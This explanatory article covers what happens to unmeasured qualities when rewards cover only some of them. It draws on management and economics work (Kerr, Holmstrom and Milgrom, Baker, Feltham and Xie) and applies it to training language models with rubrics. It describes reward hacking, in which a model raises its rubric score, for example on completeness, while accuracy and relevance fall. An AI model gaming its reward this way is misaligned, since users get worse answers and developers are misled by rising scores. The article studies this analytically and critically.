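# What happens to unmeasured quality when only some qualities are rewarded

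## What does it mean to reward only some dimensions of quality?

Most work can be good or bad in several ways, but the reward for it usually depends on only some of them. A university may promote lecturers for their publications and hope that they also teach well. Management researchers and social scientists have written about this since at least the 1970s, and they commonly observe that people do more of what is rewarded and less of the rest. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers train language models, the programs behind chat assistants, to raise a numerical score that rarely covers everything a user wants from an answer.

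### One answer, four qualities

Suppose a patient who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. A good answer is complete, covering the points that matter, such as the drug's effects on blood pressure and the kidneys. It is also accurate, relevant to the question, and brief enough that a worried person will read to the end. Completeness, accuracy, relevance and brevity are quality dimensions, meaning ways in which an output can be better or worse. If the developers reward only completeness, then it is the only measured dimension. Accuracy, relevance and brevity are unmeasured because they don't affect the reward, even though they matter to the patient.

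An answer has a quality vector q = (q₁, …, q_N), with one number per dimension, and the reward depends on only K of those numbers. The true objective, U(q₁, …, q_N), is what the person setting the reward wants, counting every dimension that matters to them. The proxy, R(q₁, …, q_K), is the measurable score that the system optimises instead. Coverage is K/N, here one quarter.

That fraction depends on which dimensions are listed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) includes safety and reasoning quality, alongside completeness, correctness and relevance, among the qualities of a good open-ended answer. Adding safety and reasoning quality to the patient's list would cut coverage from a quarter to a sixth, even if the reward stayed the same. Coverage also counts every dimension equally, though a patient would care about some more than others.

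### How a reward trains a language model

A language model writes text piece by piece, assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces at each step. Together, these probabilities determine how likely it is to give each possible answer to a question. Researchers call the model under training, viewed as a rule for assigning probabilities to answers, the policy. In a typical training step, the policy writes several answers to one question, and a scoring system gives each answer a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. Repeating this many times over many questions shifts the distribution of answers towards high scores.

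The procedure takes accuracy into account only if the score does. If the fuller answers in a group also contain more mistakes, training makes both fullness and mistakes more probable. If the fuller answers happen to be more accurate, accuracy improves too. "Effort" here refers figuratively to the room in an answer and the amount a round of training can change the model. Both are limited, and the dimensions of quality compete for them.

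The score can come from several kinds of system. A reward model learns from human or AI judgements how to score outputs. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often compare the final answer with a known solution or run a set of tests. For open-ended questions, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an output. A verifier is the program or model that checks whether an output meets a criterion or passes a test.

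The rubric reward that Mahmoud and colleagues use is easy to compute by hand. Desirable criteria carry positive weights and undesirable ones negative weights. The verifier gives a yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is

(weights of desirable criteria met + absolute weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights),

which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that the ibuprofen rubric gives 5 points for mentioning blood pressure, 3 for mentioning the kidneys and 2 for suggesting a word with a pharmacist, with a weight of −2 on recommending more than the dose on the packet. An answer that covers blood pressure and the pharmacist, and recommends no overdose, scores (5 + 2 + 2) ÷ 12 = 0.75. A sentence on the kidneys would lift it to 1. A false sentence about how ibuprofen works would leave it at 0.75, and so would three paragraphs on the history of painkillers.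 Without the overdose item, the rubric would reward completeness and nothing else.

How much it matters that only some qualities are rewarded depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard training, or selection among outputs, pushes the system towards a high proxy score. A developer can apply this pressure without training by drawing a hundred answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. For training, researchers often measure the pressure with the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's. For a starting policy π₀ and a trained policy π, it is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over answers y sampled from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as the trained policy favours answers that the starting policy would rarely have given.

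Nobody can compute the true objective directly, so experimenters substitute a gold reward, a stronger score that is withheld from training. For the ibuprofen question, it might come from a panel of physicians grading all four dimensions. A gold reward can also have faults. Mahmoud and colleagues use three leading language models as their reference panel and call it a stronger reference, not ground truth. Overoptimisation is the stretch of training or selection in which the proxy keeps rising while the true objective or the gold reward falls.

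### Under-investment, degradation and overall loss

Critics of a reward like the completeness score often fail to distinguish three claims. Under-investment means a dimension gets less effort than would be best for the true objective. Degradation means a dimension falls below its level before optimisation. Overall loss means the true objective itself falls.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a toy model of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The attributes compete for limited resources, which the model represents by capping the sum of their squares at 100. When the system optimized a proxy that included only revenue and engagement quality, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

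The same arithmetic applies to the medical answer. Suppose only completeness is measured, and accuracy, relevance and brevity equally split whatever remains of the budget of 100 after completeness gets its share. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Stage | Completeness | Each unmeasured dimension | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 5.74 | 18.23 |
| Light training | 5 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
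| More training | 7 | 4.12 | 19.37 |
| Heavy training | 9 | 2.52 | 16.55 |
| The limit | 10 | 0 | 10.00 |

The best possible allocation is 5 for each dimension. Light training reaches it, lowering accuracy, relevance and brevity from 5.74 to 5. These three dimensions have degraded without being under-invested, and the answer is better overall. Losing brevity can improve an answer, since a two-line answer that leaves out the kidneys ought to be longer. When completeness reaches 7, the unmeasured dimensions are below their best level, so they are under-invested as well as degraded, but the answer is still better overall than before training. With more training, the sum of the dimensions falls below its starting point.

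Under-investment can also occur without any degradation. Suppose a weaker model starts at 2 on every dimension, for a sum of 8, and training makes it capable enough to use the whole budget of 100. If it ends at 9 for completeness and 2.52 for each of the other dimensions, the sum has doubled and a before-and-after comparison would show gains on every dimension. Yet accuracy is at about half the level that a better reward could have produced.

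The claims therefore need different evidence. Showing degradation requires only a score for the dimension before and after. Showing overall loss also requires a judgement about how much each dimension matters, and the conclusion can depend on that judgement. If accuracy counts three times as much as each of the others, the answer at a completeness of 7 scores about 27.6, against 29.7 before training, and the modest gain in the table becomes a loss. Under-investment is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing what the best allocation would have been. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation of the proxy settles at some state, the omitted attributes end at their minimum, but they remark that this "may not even be suboptimal". A dimension can be worth so little, relative to the resources it takes, that giving it nothing is the right choice.

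### Neglect and mismeasurement

All of this concerns neglect, in which the reward does not depend on a dimension. A reward can also mismeasure a dimension, which means it covers the dimension but scores it wrongly. If the ibuprofen rubric has no criterion about truth, it neglects truth, and a false sentence does not lower the score. If the rubric asks for a mention of the kidneys, the verifier mismeasures the answer when it gives the points for a mention of "other organs".

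To isolate the verifier's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the answers and the rubric fixed and had stronger models apply the same criteria. To find what the rubric missed, they had strong judges compare answers first using the rubric and then without it. The two problems need different repairs, because a more accurate verifier will stop giving points for "other organs" but cannot deduct points for an error that no criterion mentions. In a medical run with a strong verifier, completeness rose while accuracy, relevance, conciseness and overall quality fell.

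*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of Kerr's 1975 article on management, describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company tried to reward accuracy but measured it badly, by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the company paid too little and kept quiet when it paid too much, so new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

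The same company also barely rewarded good performance. Outstanding employees received a 5 percent annual rise, and those rated above average, the normal rating, received 4 percent. Even grossly negligent employees received 3 percent. But anyone who was absent or late three times within six months lost the whole rise. An outstanding rating therefore added only one percentage point to the normal rise, while poor attendance could take away four or five, and Kerr reports that the company got attendance. A reward can thus include a dimension of quality but give it too little weight to affect what anyone does.

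Whether a measure neglects a quality or mismeasures it also depends on how finely one divides quality. The complaint count mismeasures "accuracy in paying claims" if one treats that as a single dimension. But if one splits it into avoiding underpayment and avoiding overpayment, the count measures underpayment tolerably well and neglects overpayment. Neither description is wrong, but the finer one is more useful to a manager because it shows which measure is missing.

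### Two senses of partial observability

Writers on this subject also say that an evaluator "observes only part" of quality, which can mean two things. The evaluator may see the whole output but score only some of its dimensions. With the completeness reward, for example, the false sentence is on the page, but no criterion covers it. Alternatively, the evaluator may see only part of what was done. Suppose the assistant searches a drug database before answering, finds a warning, and leaves it out. Someone who reads only the final text has no way to detect the omission, even if they care a great deal about accuracy.

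Adding a criterion for accuracy helps in the first situation. In the second, a new criterion can help only if the evaluator has access to the search record or some independent check on it. Kerr's examples include both situations. He observes that publications are easier to demonstrate than teaching, and that scoring a basket is easier to observe than setting up a teammate's shot. But spectators can see passes and a league could count them, whereas a promotion committee sees little of what happens in a lecture room.

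### Where the idea came from

Kerr's article gave management its best-known statement of the problem. He claims that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or at least pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". He supports this with examples from politics, war, medicine, universities, sport and business, which illustrate the pattern vividly but do not measure how common it is. He also concedes that some soldiers will be patriotic and some employees will care about their work whatever the reward, and that the person setting the reward is then merely a "fortunate bystander".

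Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that what Kerr called folly often makes sense, because organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once and may then be right to reward one while hoping for the other. Kerr himself lists hypocrisy among the causes of bad reward systems, since some managers are getting exactly the behaviour they claim not to want. Both points are reasons to be careful when identifying the true objective, which is what the person setting the reward wants on balance. A mission statement may not reveal that objective, and without knowing it we can't tell whether a gap in the reward is a mistake.

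Two "laws" from the same period deal with measures more generally. Washington State University's *Campbell's Law and Performance Evaluations* (2015) discusses both in relation to how academics justify themselves with statistics. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, concerns the information a measure provides. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before training, a complete medical answer may be a sign of a careful one, but once completeness is the target, it loses its value as a sign. Campbell's law, from the social scientist Donald Campbell, adds a claim about the work itself. The more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Police under pressure over their share of solved crimes can leave awkward complaints unrecorded,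 which makes the indicator inaccurate. They can also distort the work by neglecting harder cases and spending their time on the crimes that are easiest to solve. The indicator may then be perfectly accurate while the policing gets worse.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that when an objective depends on only k of n variables, a system optimising it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

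The word "often" matters in that sentence. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that the remark is not obviously true. It is likely to hold when maximising the measured variables pushes them to values that would not occur naturally, but it may fail when they only need to reach plausible values. Many ordinary answers, most of them reasonably short, satisfy a rubric that requires three relevant side effects. If the reward instead keeps growing with every further side effect, the highest-scoring answers will be unlike anything a doctor would say to a patient.

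## Why does effort move away from what is not measured?

A worker who gives more attention to one part of a job has less for the rest. If an employer starts paying extra for one part, the worker misses out on some of that extra pay by working on the others. Economists call this missed pay an opportunity cost, and it can shift effort even when the worker is neither lazy nor dishonest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this shift in effort. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover, and preferred a fixed wage. Economists at the time had trouble explaining why so many employers pay fixed wages. Holmstrom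 and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best choice, as the opponents argued.

### Two tasks and one pool of attention

In the model, a worker divides attention among several tasks. The employer cannot see this division, only imperfect signs of the results. She pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each sign. In the main version, how tiring the work is depends only on total attention, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another.

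If a teacher only has to compare pay, and an hour of drilling for the test earns an extra $5 while an hour of class discussion earns nothing extra, the teacher will spend all the discussion time on drilling instead. An employer who wants some of both must pay the same rate for both. If the employer can't measure discussion, she can't pay extra for it, so she must not pay extra for drilling either.

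Paying a fixed wage makes sense only if people will work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume they will, because people take some pleasure in working up to a limit and need incentives only to go beyond it. A worker on a fixed wage will work up to that limit, and since he doesn't mind how he divides his time, he is willing to divide it as the employer asks.

### When the best bonus is no bonus

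Home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and can badly disrupt a household. Commercial construction contracts often include one. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality standards, while a homeowner has no good measure of courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

Suppose a contractor is content to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how those hours are split between working carefully and keeping to the schedule. Suppose also that a job done without any care is worth nothing to the homeowner. On a fixed fee, the contractor will spend 30 hours on careful work and 10 on keeping to the schedule if the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, an hour of hurrying earns extra and an hour of care does not. The contractor then spends all 40 hours hurrying,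 plus any further hours the bonus encourages, and finishes on time a job that is worth nothing to the homeowner. Even a one-cent bonus has this effect, because the contractor otherwise has no preference between the two tasks.

Penalizing punctuality doesn't help either. The contractor would then spend all the hours on care, which the homeowner could have had for a fixed fee by asking. So, as Holmstrom and Milgrom prove, the best contract that combines a fixed sum with a rate for measured performance sets that rate at zero. This is true even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

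Two strong assumptions produce this all-or-nothing result, namely that hours are perfectly interchangeable and that a careless job has no value. When the tasks compete less directly, a bonus draws away only some of the attention. For a teacher whose basic-skills teaching the employer can measure without error, and whose other teaching she cannot measure at all, the best rate is

α = V₁ − V₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂).

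Here V₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and V₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The worker's cost of one more unit of unmeasured work rises at rate C₂₂ as he does more unmeasured work, and at rate C₁₂ as he does more measured work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work he drops for each extra unit of measured work.

If measured work is worth 10 a unit, unmeasured work is worth 8 a unit, and each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best pay rate for measured work is 10 − 4 = 6. If unmeasured work is worth 20, the best rate is zero, and above 20 the employer should discourage measured work. The best rate is lower still if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the rate should be higher.

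In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concluded that an employer can encourage hard-to-measure work either by paying for some measure of it, however poor, or by paying less for whatever competes with it.

The model also fits some facts about how firms pay people. In the fast-food industry, Holmstrom and Milgrom report, franchise owners paid the parent company at most 10 percent of sales, while managers of very similar company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. A franchise owner gains if the store holds its value, so she has a reason to look after it while pursuing sales. A salaried manager has no such stake, so a strong bonus on sales could lead him to neglect the store. In the electronics industry, firms tended to use their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom present both patterns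 as consistent with their theory. This is weaker evidence than a test of the theory, because other explanations could produce the same patterns.

### The same argument for a trained model

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the economic model to language models, which earn no wage and do not get tired. "Reward hacking" means raising the measured score without doing what the designers wanted. Wang and Huang assume that a trained system behaves as if it were maximising a certain sum, as economists often assume about people. They do not claim that it literally weighs up its options.

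The true objective is U = w₁q₁ + … + w_Nq_N, where the true weight w_i is how much the designer cares about dimension i. The reward covers only the first K dimensions and gives each a weight r_i. All the weights are positive. The alignment gap λ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how far the reward drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to whatever part of the true objective the system has internalised. Wang and Huang would estimate λ by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation.

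The system acts on effective weights that blend the two influences:

- for a measured dimension, λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i
- for an unmeasured dimension, (1 − λ)w_i

The system has a fixed amount of effort, B, to divide among the dimensions. Quality in each dimension rises with the effort spent on it, but each additional unit adds less than the one before. Only the term (1 − λ)w_i keeps any effort on an unmeasured dimension, which is roughly the role that willing work played for the contractor.

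Wang and Huang's first proposition is that no unmeasured dimension gets more effort than it would in the allocation that is best for the designer. The proof is easiest to follow when every dimension gets some effort. In the best allocation, the last unit of effort must add the same value in every dimension, because otherwise moving a unit from one dimension to another would improve the total. If μ is this common value, w_i is the true weight of dimension i, and g_i′ is the quality that one more unit of effort adds in that dimension, then w_i × g_i′ = μ for every i. The system's own allocation satisfies the same condition, but with effective weights in place of true weights and a different common value, μ*.

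The ratio of effective weight to true weight is 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and 1 − λ + λr_i/w_i for a measured one. The second ratio is larger because r_i is positive.

Suppose some unmeasured dimension received at least its best share. Because returns diminish, one more unit of effort there would add no more quality than it does in the best allocation, which requires μ* to be at most (1 − λ)μ. Every other unmeasured dimension would then also receive at least its best share, and every measured dimension would receive strictly more than its best share, because its ratio is above 1 − λ. The shares would add up to more than the budget, which is impossible. So every unmeasured dimension gets strictly less than its best share.

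Wang and Huang also claim that the system's allocation always differs from the best one and has a lower true value. This follows when the best allocation puts some effort into every dimension, but it can fail when the best allocation leaves one out. For example, suppose two dimensions have true weights of 10 and 1, the budget is 5, and quality equals the natural logarithm of 1 + effort. With all five units on the first dimension, extra effort there would add value at a rate of 10/6, or about 1.67, while effort on the second would add value at a rate of only 1. The best allocation therefore puts nothing into the second dimension, and a reward that ignores it does no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also allowed for this possibility.

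### Four dimensions, two of them measured

Suppose the reward for the answer about ibuprofen covers completeness and relevance but leaves out accuracy and brevity. All four dimensions have a true weight of 1, and the two rewarded ones also have a reward weight of 1. Quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the budget is 100 units of effort. The best allocation spends 25 units on each dimension, which makes each quality 5 and the true value 20.

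With λ = 0.8, completeness and relevance each have an effective weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and accuracy and brevity each have 0.2. When quality is the square root of effort, effort divides in proportion to the squares of these weights, here 1, 1, 0.04 and 0.04. Completeness and relevance therefore get about 48.1 units of effort each, and accuracy and brevity get about 1.9 each. The table shows the same calculation for other values of λ.

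| λ | Effort on each measured dimension | Effort on each unmeasured dimension | Measured total | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 19.9 |
| 0.5 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| 0.8 | 48.1 | 1.9 | 13.9 | 16.6 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At λ = 0.8, the measured total has risen by 39 percent while the true value has fallen by 17 percent. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement down the table.

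The true value also falls slowly at first and faster as λ rises. At λ = 0.2, the unmeasured dimensions have lost more than a fifth of their effort, but the true value has dropped by less than 1 percent. Near the best allocation, a unit of effort adds almost the same value wherever it goes, so moving a few units barely lowers the true value. Later moves take effort from dimensions that already get too little and add it to dimensions that hardly benefit from more. Between λ = 0.8 and λ = 1, the measured total gains less than 0.3, while the true value loses 2.5.

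The numbers come out neatly because of the square root and the equal weights, which are convenient choices rather than facts about any language model. Wang and Huang report no experiments and list controlled tests as future work. They also acknowledge that effort spent on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one, which the simple version leaves out.

### What the distortion index can predict

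Wang and Huang propose a distortion index D_i, which is the effective weight of a dimension divided by its true weight. A developer would calculate it before releasing a system to predict where quality will suffer. Assuming that effort produces quality in the same way in every dimension, they predict that a measured dimension will get more than its best share of effort if its index is above 1, and less if it is below 1.

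The rule is wrong in both directions. Take three dimensions with true weights of 1, λ = 0.5, and quality again equal to the square root of effort. The reward puts a weight of 1.1 on the first dimension, 10 on the second and 0 on the third. The effective weights, which here equal the indices, are 1.05, 5.5 and 0.5. By the rule, the first dimension should get too much effort, but it gets 3.5 percent of the budget when its best share is 33 percent, because the second dimension gets almost 96 percent.

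The rule makes the opposite error if the reward weights in the four-dimension example are 0.9 instead of 1. Completeness then has an index of 0.92, so the rule predicts under-investment, but the effort spent on completeness is about 47.7, nearly twice its best share of 25.

Judging each dimension by itself is a mistake because all of them compete for one budget. The conditions in the proof show that, when every dimension gets some effort, a dimension gets more than its best share exactly when its index is greater than μ*/μ, the ratio of the two common values. In examples with equal true weights and square-root quality, this ratio is the square root of the average squared effective weight. It is about 3.25 in the three-dimension example, far above the first dimension's index of 1.05. In the amended four-dimension example, it is about 0.67, which is below the index of 0.92.

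A fixed threshold of 1 could not have worked anyway, because the same behaviour can produce different indices. With λ = 0.8 and reward weights of 1, the effective weights are 1 for measured dimensions and 0.2 for unmeasured ones. With λ = 0.5 and reward weights of 4, they are 2.5 and 0.5. The ratio is five to one in both cases, so the system divides its effort identically, but the index of a measured dimension is 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

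The index is still useful for comparing dimensions within one system. The dimension with the lowest index is always the safest prediction of neglect, since the proof applies to whichever dimension has the lowest ratio. Contrary to Wang and Huang's claim, the index does not rank the amounts of effort unless the true weights are equal. A very important dimension with a low index can still get more effort than a trivial one with a high index.

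Calculating the index for a real reward model is harder than it looks from the formula. Wang and Huang say that developers can get r_i by automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute how a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. But a reward model's input is text, which contains no adjustable number for accuracy. Someone has to produce pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy, which is close to the experiment Wang and Huang suggest for models whose internals are hidden. The designer's own weights also have to be determined, and Wang and Huang suggest using expert judgement or studies of users.

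*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a "distortion index" based on Wang and Huang's. It measures how far a set of test probes falls short of covering each dimension. A high value therefore marks a dimension that the probes miss, whereas in Wang and Huang's formula unmeasured dimensions have the lowest values, so figures from the two indices are not directly comparable. Because Nadaf's version leaves out the true weights and reward weights, it can reveal a gap in coverage but cannot predict which covered dimensions will get too much effort.

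### A reward can be one number without being blind

Wang and Huang say their result follows from assumptions that no alignment researcher should be able to deny. One is that an evaluation reduces the N dimensions of quality to a smaller number, K. They explicitly place no restriction on how it does so, which makes the assumption too weak to support their conclusion.

Suppose an evaluator reads the ibuprofen answer, judges all four qualities correctly, and reports only their sum. This satisfies the assumption, because the evaluation reduces four dimensions to one. But it causes no distortion, because the reward is identical to the true objective, so a system that maximises it will choose the best allocation whatever the value of λ.

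The proof works because Wang and Huang's formula for effective weights contains a stronger assumption, that the reward does not respond at all to the dimensions after the first K. Splitting completeness and relevance into two separate scores, or twenty, would not make the reward respond to those dimensions.

Wang and Huang anticipate an objection of this kind from people who favour a single overall score for everything an AI system does. They reply that one number gives the system only one direction in which to improve and leaves every direction at right angles to it uncontrolled. This is true, but it does no harm when the score is correct. If the true objective is the sum of four qualities, the uncontrolled directions are trades, such as one point less brevity for one point more accuracy, that change neither the score nor the true objective. A single number does hide which quality has fallen,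 which makes it harder for a developer to diagnose a fault, but the optimiser does not need that information to find the best answer.

Earlier economic work had already emphasized how a measure relates to the objective. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that paying workers on a measure that differs from the employer's objective generally fails to produce the best incentives, even when the workers do not mind risk. How much the contract achieves depends on the relationship between measure and objective. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, later described performance measures by their distortion and risk, not by how many things they measure.

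Holmström gives a simple case in which a single measure causes trouble even though it is perfectly precise. The employer values only the main task, but the measure adds up effort on that task and effort on manipulating the figures. Strong incentives then lead the worker to do some of each, and the employer pays for worthless performance. The trouble arises because the measure includes something the employer doesn't want, not because it omits something she values.

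The evaluator in the ibuprofen example is a thought experiment, since no developer has a score that equals the true objective. The distinction still matters for deciding what to fix. Making a single score depend on accuracy can bring effort back, but splitting the score into more numbers doesn't help if none of them depends on accuracy. Rewarding every quality isn't enough either, because in the three-dimension example a measured quality lost nearly all its effort to one with a much larger reward. Kerr's insurance company had a similar problem.

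An evaluator can sometimes get the effort she wants even when she has fewer measurements than there are activities to choose from. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. A student with limited time can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, so studying is not the quickest way to raise either score. If the grade depends on the test alone, the student cheats. But if each score counts for half the grade, the student studies, because an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5.

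Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can induce a given pattern of effort unless the person can swap some of it for other activities, keep every measured score at least as high, and have time left over. They also show that if any scoring rule that never penalizes better scores can induce the pattern, a weighted sum of the scores can too. In the classroom, the condition fails if cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can then replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same two scores, and have 12 minutes left over. No weighting of test and homework will then persuade a student who cares only about the grade to study.

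## When do unmeasured qualities hold up or improve?

The proof that unmeasured dimensions lose effort depends on total effort being fixed, so that more effort on one dimension leaves less for the others. In many jobs the tradeoff is less strict. A teacher can stay late, and preparing pupils for a reading test may also help them write. Economists have analyzed several such cases, and in some of them an unmeasured quality holds steady or improves.

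### When tasks compete and when they help each other

The rule that Holmstrom and Milgrom give for a teacher's bonus has a fuller version, for an employer who measures basic-skills teaching with some error and cannot measure the rest of the teaching at all. The best rate is then

α = (V₁ − V₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂² ÷ C₂₂)].

The numerator is the rule for a perfect measure, where V₁ is the value of a little more measured work and V₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. In the denominator, r is the teacher's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and C₁₁ is the rate at which the cost of one more unit of measured work rises as the teacher does more of it. The term in round brackets is small when effort responds strongly to pay, so noise reduces the bonus most for a teacher whose effort barely responds to pay.

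The cross-term C₁₂ is how much harder an extra unit of measured work makes the next unit of unmeasured work. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes. For example, an evening spent marking practice tests can leave a teacher too tired to plan a debate. If it is negative, the tasks are complements, as when the reading a teacher does for a grammar lesson makes a discussion class easier to prepare. If it is zero, doing more of one task makes the other neither harder nor easier.

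A made-up teacher willingly puts 4 units of effort into measured work and 4 into unmeasured work without any bonus. Adding x units of measured work and y units of unmeasured work costs the teacher ½x² + ½y² + cxy, where c is the cross-term. A unit of either kind is worth 3 to the school, which measures the first kind perfectly and pays a bonus of 3 per unit for it. The teacher adjusts until the last unit of measured work costs what it earns (x + cy = 3) and the last unit of unmeasured work costs nothing (y + cx = 0).

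| Cross-term | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Best level of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ (substitutes) | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 (independent) | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| −½ (complements) | 8 | 6 | 10 |

The last column gives the effort the school would pay for if it could measure both kinds of teaching. Unmeasured teaching is below that level in every row, but the bonus lowers it only when the tasks are substitutes. With independent costs, it stays at 4. Unmeasured teaching is still neglected in that case, because 7 would be better, but dropping the bonus would not raise it.

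The formula gives a best bonus of 3 when costs are independent, 1.5 for substitutes and 4.5 for complements. With complements, the school should pay more for a unit of measured teaching than the unit is worth, because each measured unit brings half a unit of unmeasured teaching with it. At a bonus of 4.5, unmeasured effort rises to 7, still short of 10.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the formula includes how work on one task makes another easier or harder for the worker, but not how the tasks combine to benefit the employer. For example, a teacher who earns a bonus only for basic skills has no extra reason to teach creative thinking, even if the school believes basic skills are of little use without it, because that belief does not make creative thinking any easier to teach.

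### How closely the measure follows the objective

Two tests of the same subject can have very different effects on teaching. A history exam made up of short essays gives teachers a reason to work on writing, even if the examiners award no marks for style, while a multiple-choice exam does not. The effect on unmeasured qualities depends on which activities raise the score and whether those activities also produce what the school wants.

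*Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (Feltham and Xie, 1994) turned this idea into a number, and Baker later gave it a geometric form. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows how the number relates to the employer's loss.

Suppose a worker puts effort a₁, …, a_n into n activities. The work is worth d₁a₁ + … + d_na_n to the employer, and the measure is y₁a₁ + … + y_na_n. The list d gives the value of a unit of effort on each activity, and the list y gives the amount that unit adds to the measure. Effort costs the worker ½(a₁² + … + a_n²), so effort on one activity does not change the cost of effort on another. The worker does not mind risk and earns s for each point of the measure. We write d·y for d₁y₁ + … + d_ny_n.

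One more unit of effort on activity i earns s × y_i and costs a_i, so the worker chooses a_i = s × y_i. The surplus, which is the value of the work minus its cost to the worker, is then

s(d·y) − ½s²(y·y).

This is largest when s = (d·y) ÷ (y·y), where it equals ½(d·y)² ÷ (y·y). An employer who could simply dictate effort would set a_i = d_i and obtain ½(d·d). Dividing the first surplus by the second gives

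(d·y)² ÷ [(d·d)(y·y)] = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between d and y when both are drawn as arrows. A measure that points the same way as the objective achieves the whole ideal surplus, and a measure at right angles to it achieves nothing.

If two activities are equally valuable and the measure responds to only one, the arrows are 45 degrees apart and the best attainable surplus is half of the ideal. With N equally valuable activities and a measure that counts K of them equally, the best attainable surplus is K/N of the ideal, and K/N is also the coverage. In this model, rewarding only the completeness of the ibuprofen answer, one of four equally valuable qualities, would achieve a quarter of the ideal. If completeness mattered three times as much as each of the other three qualities, the fraction would be three quarters (9/12), although coverage would still be one quarter.

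None of this loss comes from diverted effort. Here, effort on one activity doesn't make effort on another more difficult, and the worker does nothing without pay, so the unmeasured activities get no effort either before or after the measured ones are rewarded.

A measure that includes a worthless activity can produce the same angle as one that omits a valuable activity. In Holmström's example of manipulated figures, the employer values one activity but the measure adds up two. The arrows are again 45 degrees apart, and the best attainable surplus is again half of the ideal. The best bonus differs, though. When the measure omits a valuable activity, the employer should pay the full rate of 1, because all the effort the bonus induces is valuable. When the measure includes a worthless activity, the best rate is ½, and at a rate of 1 the cost of the useless effort wipes out the whole surplus.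 The cosine therefore gives the size of the loss under the best bonus, but it doesn't show which fault caused the loss.

Budde also extends the ratio to activities that interact, where it depends on the cost function as well as the angle. For the teacher in the table, the measure and the objective are 45 degrees apart in every row, but the best bonus achieves a quarter of the possible gain over a fixed wage when the tasks are substitutes, half when they are independent and three quarters when they are complements.

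The squared cosine still applies after some changes to the contract. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) considers a worker who cannot pay the employer, so the employer cannot offset the bonus with a negative fixed wage. The best bonus is then half as large, and the employer earns only half of the ideal profit even with a perfectly aligned measure. Misalignment still multiplies that profit by cos²θ.

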